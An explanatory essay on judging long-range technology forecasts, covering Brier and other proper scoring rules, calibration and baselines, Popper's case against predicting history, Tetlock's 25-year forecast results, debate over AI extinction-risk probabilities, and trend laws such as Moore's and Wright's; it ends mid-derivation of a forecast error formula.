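# Evaluating predictions of transformative technology: how to tell a well-grounded forecast from prophecy

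## What a technology forecast is and how it is scored

A technology forecast is a claim about the future of a machine, method or field of science, with stated grounds and an outcome that others can check by a stated date. Governments, firms and investors rely on such claims when they plan decades ahead. The claims with the most at stake are about transformative technology, which people expect to change the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Writers have predicted changes of that size from electricity, atomic power, space travel, computers and artificial intelligence. Many of these predictions were prophecies rather than forecasts, because people held them without grounds others could check or without any outcome that would count against them.

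A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in 1972 about the year 2000 has a horizon of 28 years. "Long-range" usually means ten years or more. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used it to mean ten to fifty years. Working with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they gave four rounds of questionnaires to panels of experts on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. They thought that projecting trends five to ten years ahead was fairly reliable, but that beyond this forecasters had to rely on intuition instead of theory. They argued that planners act on guesses about the distant future anyway, so someone should at least collect the guesses systematically.

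Anyone who uses a long-range forecast must decide how much to trust it before its date arrives. They have to judge it by its content and by how accurate similar forecasts have been, and measuring that accuracy requires a scoring method.

### Precise and vague claims

The 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, a study of how long population and industry could keep expanding, forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by the year 2000, which anyone can check against measurements. The book also gives the basis for the forecast. Instruments at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had recorded the gas since 1958, the level was rising by about 1.5 ppm a year, and the figure of 380 came from calculations of how air, oceans and living things exchange carbon. Annual averages from NOAA (2024), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, put the level at 369.71 ppm in 2000 and above 380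 for the first time in 2006. The forecast was therefore about 10 ppm too high, or six years too early. The predicted rise from the 1971 level of 326.32 ppm was nearly a quarter larger than the real one.

Gordon and Helmer predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) asked how many services count as "many", and whether a machine would count as "high-IQ" if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it could beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the prediction had come true by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but on a stricter reading it failed.

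Long-range forecasts don't have to be this vague. The same summary of the year 2000 gives a world population of 5.1 billion, which a demographer can check. For 2100, Gordon and Helmer recorded 8 billion, as a figure thoughtful people found conceivable rather than a firm prediction. When Bauman reviewed the forecasts for RAND in 2020, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, the population was already 7.8 billion. Because Gordon and Helmer had given a number, she could see that it was too low eighty years before 2100.

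Vague wording can also affect the answers experts give. Gordon and Helmer asked one panel for the year by which "personality control drugs" had an even chance of being in use, and the median answer was 2050. They suspected that panelists were reading the phrase differently, so they rewrote it to specify widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions. The median moved fifty years earlier, to 2000, but the panel's membership had also changed between rounds. Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that the clearer wording had narrowed the spread of answers, and they were less sure that it had moved the median.

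Modern forecasting contests deal with this by setting in advance how each question will be resolved, that is, how a forecast will be ruled right or wrong once the date has come. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test for AI forecasting systems, is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 settles it.

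When no statistic exists to settle a forecast, the forecaster can name a judge. Muehlhauser gives the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked whether either of two groups would have "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. The question named two people to decide, and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. Naming judges makes it possible to score a claim that would otherwise be too vague, but it adds some expense and makes the forecast partly a prediction of what the judges will decide.

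### Hit rates and calibration

The simplest summary of a forecaster's record is the hit rate, the share of resolved predictions that turned out correct. It doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was. As Muehlhauser points out, a forecaster who is right half the time has done badly if she claimed 90% confidence in each prediction, but her confidence was accurate if she claimed 50%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the stated chance was between 80 and 100%, it rained only about half the time. The forecaster was overconfident in that range and could correct for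 it by adjusting the stated probabilities.

Good calibration is not the same as knowing much, though. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin tosses by saying 50% every time.

### The Brier score

Brier's paper proposed a score that takes in both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also uses, the score for one forecast is

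(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen pays (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If the event happens, she pays (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Saying 50% costs 0.25 either way. (Brier's own version added up the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, and his figures need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.)

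Because the Brier score squares each error, it penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and seven of them happen. Although her hit rate is 70%, her Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if she had given every event a 50% chance.

Brier wanted a scoring rule that forecasters could not exploit. The weathermen he knew sometimes found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a simple example of a rule that can be exploited, in which a forecaster's reward equals the probability she gave to whatever happened. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, but she can raise it to 0.70 by exaggerating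 and claiming to be certain of sun.

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as a rule under which a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she states the probability she really believes. It is *strictly* proper if no other answer does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a little algebra shows why. Let q be what she believes and p what she states. Her expected penalty is

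q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right, q(1 − q), is the penalty she must expect because she is unsure, and she can't change it by reporting a different probability. The second is the extra penalty she should expect for reporting a probability other than the one she believes, and it is zero only when p = q. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) uses the example of a 60% belief. Reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while rounding up to 100% raises it to 0.40. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them.

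The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, another proper rule, whose penalty grows without limit as a forecaster nears certainty in something false. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data is collected.

A good Brier score also doesn't show that someone's probabilities are safe to act on, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out. If a forecaster says 95% about events that happen 85% of the time, her overconfidence adds only (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01 to her Brier score by the formula above. But an engineer who relies on her forecasts will see three times as many failures as he planned for.

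### Baselines and hard questions

A score needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should be able to beat, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". Brier's paper gives an example with ten forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best forecast to repeat every time was 30%, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale. The forecaster did better, scoring about 0.095, so he could tell wet periods from dry ones. Brier added that nobody knows the 30% beforehand. A real forecaster would have to estimate it from climate records.

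Those records are a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster compares with a new one to estimate its probability. Rain forecasters have thousands of cases and little reason to dispute which ones to use, but transformative technologies have few precedents, and the choice among them can determine the estimate. A new machine looks promising compared with steam and electricity, but much less so compared with every invention whose backers called it revolutionary.

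The carbon dioxide forecast came within 3% of the true level over a horizon of 28 years, but a simple baseline would have been closer. Adding the book's own 1.5 ppm a year to the 1971 level for 29 years gives 369.8 ppm, about 0.1 ppm from the true level. The forecast's accuracy is therefore no evidence of skill here, although one case doesn't show that straight-line projections beat careful models in general.

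A hit rate also doesn't show how difficult the forecasts were. Muehlhauser observes that anyone can make many correct forecasts by choosing easy ones, such as that world population in ten years will be larger than 5 billion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' political forecasts over many years, accounted for difficulty by offering fixed sets of answers that covered every possibility. He could then calculate how often a "dart-throwing chimp" would be right, which is half the time with two possible answers and a third of the time with three. A 50% hit rate is therefore no better than chance on questions with two answers, but better than chance on questions with three.

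The Brier score doesn't solve this problem. If events of some type happen with frequency b, a forecaster who knows only b will score b(1 − b) on average. That is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so someone who forecasts only rare events can score well without any further insight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with fifty questions of each type. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin-toss questions, for an overall score of about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin-toss questions, for a better overall score of about 0.10. Yet the first forecaster is surely more useful if the rare events are wars or disasters.

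ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, used a difficulty-adjusted Brier score as its official measure until March 2026. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjustment gives more credit for doing well on hard questions, and for part of the test it estimates difficulty from how all the competing methods performed. This works when many forecasters have answered the same questions, which is rarely the case for old predictions about technology.

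### Possibility, timing, use and effect

A prediction about technology may be about what will be possible, when it will arrive, how widely people will use it, or how it will affect society. Gordon and Helmer's report contains all four kinds. It predicts that molecular engineering will make it possible to correct hereditary defects by 2000, a claim about possibility that one success in one laboratory would confirm. On timing, the median expert gave reliable weather forecasts an even chance of arriving by 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. The report also predicts widespread and accepted use of personality-control drugs by 1984, which depends on law and taste as much as on chemistry. Finally, it raises the possibility that automation will cause "serious social upheavals". Checking that prediction requires deciding what counts as an upheaval and whether automation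 caused it.

People mix these up, including the experts who make the forecasts. In a few cases the weapons panel's final date for a system fell later than its earlier dates for either normal or crash development. Gordon and Helmer thought the most likely reason was that respondents had at first assumed, without saying so, a decision to build the system, and only in the last round gave a date for having it ready. People who score forecasts also make this mistake. Muehlhauser reports that a study Open Philanthropy commissioned treated every old forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. That reading does not suit a forecast such as one from 1987 that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990.

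A prediction of transformation comes true only if the technology works, arrives roughly on time, spreads, and then has the predicted effect. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole prediction has only about a 41% chance.

People disagree about whether anyone can put sensible numbers on such a chain. Some think nobody can predict the long-run future, however careful the method. Others think some measured trends are steady enough to extend, as the rise in carbon dioxide was. A third group thinks informed judgement deserves trust, provided someone checks the forecasts against what happens. A fourth sees predictions of transformation as religion in technical language, whether or not they include numbers.

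## The case that the long-run future cannot be predicted

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had proved that nobody can predict the future course of history. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws toward an end that social scientists can work out in advance. His main example was Marxism, whose followers expected capitalism to fall about as confidently as astronomers expect the next eclipse.

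### Popper's two kinds of prediction

In his 1948 lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", Popper argued that the comparison with astronomy misunderstands science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he separated conditional predictions (if X happens, Y will follow) from unconditional prophecies (Y will happen). Scientists mostly make conditional predictions. A physicist can say under what conditions a boiler will explode. Popper thought economists could do the same, for example by predicting that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the state controls prices and nobody punishes offenders.

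Popper used "prophecy" to mean any unconditional claim about the future, including a well-founded one such as the date of an eclipse. Scientists can justify a prophecy by combining a conditional prediction with evidence that the condition holds. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can tell the patient to expect a rash. To predict the distant future, though, a forecaster has to know that the conditions will still hold then. Astronomers know this because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Empty space protects it from interference, and the planets keep repeating the same motions. Popper thought such systems were rare in nature and that modern society was certainly not one of them.

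The chemistry of air and oceans supports a conditional prediction about how far carbon dioxide will rise if people burn a given amount of fuel. To forecast the carbon dioxide level in the year 2000, *The Limits to Growth* also had to assume how much fuel people would burn over the next 28 years, which can't be worked out from chemistry.

### The growth of knowledge

Popper later decided that he had only shown historicism to be a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he offered what he considered a real refutation:

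1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

He concluded that no scientific theory of historical development could serve as a basis for prediction, and that historicism collapses.

The argument depends on its second step. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper defends this step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, they would have made the discovery then. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof but said he had one, which he eventually published in 1982. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific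 methods to predict its own future results.

Popper's argument looks very damaging to forecasts of transformative technology, which are largely about things nobody has invented yet. But he said it rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. The number of fifty-year-olds in a country twenty years from now, for example, depends very little on new discoveries, so the argument hardly applies to forecasts of it.

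A more basic objection is that the second step is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, if "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be much of it or that it will matter. The article still holds that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, but because they have done so in the past, not because logic requires it. I think this objection defeats the claim of a strict proof and leaves an empirical question about how much discoveries upset predictions.

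People can also foresee an invention in outline without knowing how to make it, as some did with television early in the twentieth century. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed Popper's book in *Historical Laws* (1959), thought it was too early to announce the collapse of historicism, partly because history itself shapes how knowledge grows. If he was right, someone who knows how much money and talent is going into a field may be able to say something about how fast it will advance.

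### Predicting a rate of improvement

Suppose a forecaster says that batteries will get 10% cheaper every year for twenty years, falling to about an eighth of today's price. She doesn't claim to know which materials or factory methods will achieve this. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper's second step doesn't rule out her forecast, because she is predicting the combined effect of many inventions without predicting what any of them will be.

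Popper would answer that a law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend is a fact about one place and period, and can stop or reverse. In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, he accepts that some trends have explanations but says they persist only as long as certain initial conditions do. For example, batteries might keep getting cheaper only while demand grows, firms keep investing and the chemistry leaves room for improvement. A forecast that batteries will keep getting cheaper is therefore conditional, and to make it unconditional the forecaster has to predict the conditions too.

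This is a good reason to distrust anyone who extends a trend without asking what has driven it. But it doesn't show that the conditions behind the trend are about to change, and a forecaster who lists those conditions can check them over time. Finding out whether rates of improvement usually persist requires statistics.

Someone who correctly predicted how fast batteries will get cheaper over the next twenty years still wouldn't know what people will use them for by then, or whether a discovery in another field will have made them obsolete. Popper's argument is therefore much stronger against predictions of a technology's effect on society than against predictions of its cost or performance.

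### What Expert Political Judgment found

Other sceptics think that societies are at least as sensitive to small accidents as weather simulations, in which a tiny error in the starting data can ruin the forecast within weeks. As evidence, they often cite *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's 2005 book about his project scoring experts' political forecasts.

Tetlock asked specialists for probabilities about countries inside and outside their field. He asked, for example, whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years, and whether defence's share of its spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten. The experts did little better inside their fields than outside them, and they had trouble beating simple base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

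In *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of these experts "declined toward chance five years out". He also wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

Muehlhauser looked up the scores behind this and found a smaller decline than he had expected, not a fall to chance at five years. The 2005 book compared "short-term" forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" ones that mostly covered three to five. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by then, and no 25-year ones. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, notes that accuracy remained significantly above chance, and suggests that Tetlock may have been too pessimistic about his own data. The project therefore gives some support to the view that accuracy falls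 as forecasts reach further ahead, but it couldn't show how far accuracy falls after ten or twenty years.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked small groups some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecast periods ended in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, and which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock asked about borders only in 1997.

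Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, eleven counted as nuclear specialists and nine as specialists in borders and secession. Participants worked quickly, spending about a minute on each country for the nuclear questions, and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero.

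The table gives Brier scores at 25 years. The events happened in 5 of 42 nuclear questions and 9 of 40 border questions, and the scores for the simple rules follow from these rates.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear status | Borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The true base rate, known only in hindsight | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "Nothing changes" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

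In forecasting which countries would go nuclear, the specialists had less than half the error of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in 1988 and 1997 exactly how many countries would do so, but not which ones. Averaged over 5, 10 and 25 years, the specialists' error score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other participants, who were well-educated generalists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the generalists were wrong 45% of the time.

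Specialists in borders, however, did slightly worse than generalists, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, although both groups beat the base rate. Errors also grew about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

This is evidence against the claim that nobody can see anything 25 years ahead, but its strength is harder to judge. The five nuclear "events" come from only three countries, because Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years and about India in one. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge the sceptic's complaint that these were easy questions in a calm period. They also checked whether the specialists' advantage came only from the easy countries, and found that it remained when they counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard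 cases.

A single different event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat at an average of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened before 2007, the others would have scored better, with a Brier score over the two horizons together of 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. Nobody can tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the danger correctly or were lucky.

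The results are also weak evidence for or against Popper's argument. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006. These were excellent forecasts, but they concerned the spread of a weapon that physicists had worked out in the 1940s. The forecaster had to judge governments' motives and progress but didn't have to anticipate any scientific discovery. Predicting the effects of a machine that doesn't exist yet is harder.

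### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the narrower argument that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think none of the three ways of justifying a probability works for these estimates.

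Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer has records of thousands of similar drivers, and its estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% or so depending on which records it uses. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one can learn from these whether developers will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

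Deducing the probability of an event requires a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, even though nobody has recorded such an impact, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory connects technical progress and government decisions to human extinction. Some researchers estimate the computing power an advanced AI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this comparison far weaker than those about asteroids. The comparison also doesn't address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

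That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting contests, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few people changed their minds, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the written explanations were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

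Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, which can normally make up for a missing explanation, can't do so for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. So many are needed because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on each of those the second forecaster's expected score is worse by at most 0.01², or 0.0001.

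That number depends heavily on the setup, because someone testing forecasters could ask only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If all her estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is good reason to suspect that her estimates are too high. Large overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable. The more serious problem is that a good record on floods and bank failures might not carry over to AI.

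Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. They add that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report the average of the probabilities she considers possible, and a few high values can dominate that average. If she thinks the risk is probably 1 in 10,000 but sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10, her average is about 1%. This last point is weaker evidence of bias, since someone weighing expected losses needs that average.

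Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. The difficulty with these forecasts is often the wording of the question. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought exam results were weak evidence of AI's effect on the world.

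### Deciding without a reliable estimate

In the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. This doesn't answer their main point, because a person can hold a coherent degree of belief without giving a government good reason to act on it.

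A better reply is that the government has to do something, and that any choice implies a view of the risk. Imagine a policy that costs $100 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If p is the chance of the catastrophe, the policy is worth its cost when

p × 0.5 × $100 trillion > $100 billion

which means when p is above 0.2%. An official who rejects the policy on grounds of cost is acting as if p were lower than that, whether or not she ever writes down a number.

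The calculation also shows that a very rough estimate can be enough for some decisions but useless for others. The tournament's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of eight, but both are above 0.2%, so both groups would favour this policy. If it cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and only the first group would favour it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the "half" in this example is as much a guess as p. A reader commented on their essay that forecasters seem to imagine AI becoming more capable without becoming safer. The reader thought this unrealistic, because companies try to make their systems more controllable anyway as part of building a good product, so it is hard to estimate what the risk would be without a given policy, or how much the policy would reduce it.

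They advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Popper drew a similar lesson from his argument. He wanted governments to pursue one specific goal at a time, so that they could notice unexpected harm and correct it, instead of planning a whole society around a future they couldn't know.

This approach works well when cheap and reversible measures are available. But a costly policy whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of catastrophe is never worthwhile if that risk is negligible, so the approach always rejects it. Assuming that the risk is negligible would lead to the same decision, and that assumption is itself an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and another commenter asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk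 reliably. They reply to such concerns by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about who must justify themselves to whom, and people who would bear the risk if the government did nothing may reasonably ask for a justification too.

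## The case for extending measured trends

Popper warned that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Forecasters who extend trends accept this, but they think the conditions often change slowly and that old price records can show how slowly. They measure how fast the price of a product such as memory chips or solar panels has been falling and assume it will keep falling at about that rate. The better forecasts of this kind also include a calculation of their likely error.

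### Moore's law and Wright's law

In the 1970s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost = B e^(−rt)

t is the time in years, B is the starting cost and r is the rate of improvement. If r is 0.10, the cost falls by just under 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

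The engineer Theodore Wright found a different pattern in 1936, when he studied what it cost to build aeroplanes. Cost fell with the number of planes a factory had already made:

cost = B x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, B is now the cost of the first unit, and w is a constant for the technology. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is about 20% if w is 0.32. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright looked only at cheaper manufacture of a fixed design. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries, where new designs also bring costs down.

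The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an industry's cumulative production doubles every two years and its costs fall by 20% every two years. This fits Moore's law, with costs falling 20% every two years, and also Wright's law, with costs falling 20% with every doubling of cumulative production. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws are equivalent whenever production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at rate g, the two formulas describe the same history, with w = r/g.

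Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. If an industry has been doubling its production every two years while its costs fell by 20%, both laws fit equally well. If production then began doubling every year, costs would fall by 36% every two years under Wright's law, but still by 20% under Moore's. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidize a technology or wait for it to get cheaper. But a correlation between production and cost doesn't show that subsidies will work. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production.

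### The law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a much bolder conclusion from trends in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that people underestimate long-term progress because they assume it will continue at today's pace. He regarded technology as an evolutionary process, and thought such processes speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design better ones. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on improving them, so the growth rate itself rises.

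Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve in which it improves slowly, then very fast, then levels off as it exhausts its potential. His central claim is that a new paradigm then takes over, so that the S-curves together make up continuing exponential growth. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits, which made Moore's law the fifth paradigm. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

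He also gave a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power available:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and multiplies the second equation, the growth rate rises exponentially too. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The formula he prints at the end has t² in the exponent, which is slower than that, but his assumptions do imply a double exponential.)

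The result depends heavily on the assumption that each new piece of knowledge adds as much power as the last. Kurzweil considers this conservative, since separate innovations often multiply each other's effects. But if improvements get harder to find, so that power grows only with the square root of knowledge, the same feedback loop with constant spending makes power grow at a constant rate. The argument that progress accelerates therefore has to rest on the data rather than the model.

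The data on computing are impressive, but the claim that a new paradigm will always take over rests on four transitions in one field. In a reply published by Edge, Kurzweil argued that as a paradigm reaches its limits, the pressure to find another increases. But that pressure doesn't guarantee that another exists. Energy companies have had a strong incentive to find cheaper coal, yet after inflation it costs about what it did in 1890.

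Some of his predictions are also easier to check than others. He forecast that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The brain estimate is debatable, but people can measure what $1,000 buys, provided they know that from 2000 onward he counts a cheaper kind of calculation, which raises the figure by a factor of about 100. He also predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which is harder to check because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

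### Testing trends on old prices

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how wrong people would have been if they had simply extended past trends. They collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with records of 10 to 39 years. They then ran hindcasts, in which they chose a past year, fitted a formula using only the data from before it, forecast the later costs and compared these forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for six formulas.

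Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production, which attributes progress to economies of scale, was less accurate over short periods. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Adding a factor to a formula usually improves its fit to past data, so a close fit is weak evidence that the formula will forecast well.

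Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. At the growth rate Nagy and colleagues report, a typical forecast would be off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's argument requires. Lafond and colleagues found similar results for 51 products. Both comparisons are somewhat biased towards Wright's law, because the hindcasts used the production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

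### Why a trend forecast is a distribution

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to the logarithm of cost, which assumes that a price above the line will soon return to it. Solar prices had risen shortly before their data ended, so their solar forecast begins with a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that each year's price starts from wherever the last one ended. This is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

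y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, about −0.10 for a technology that gets 10% cheaper every year. The shock n is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. If K is 0.15, the price typically ends the year about 15% above or below what the drift alone would give.

After t years the price has drifted by μt and absorbed t shocks:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ

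A forecaster doesn't know μ, so she estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. If her estimate is μ̂, she forecasts y(0) + μ̂t. Subtracting this from the true value gives her error:

error = (μ − μ̂)t + n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ

The variance of independent shocks adds up, so t future shocks contribute tK². Her estimate of the drift comes from m past shocks, and averaging them leaves it with a variance of K²/m. Because she multiplies that mistake by t, it contributes t²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

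error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

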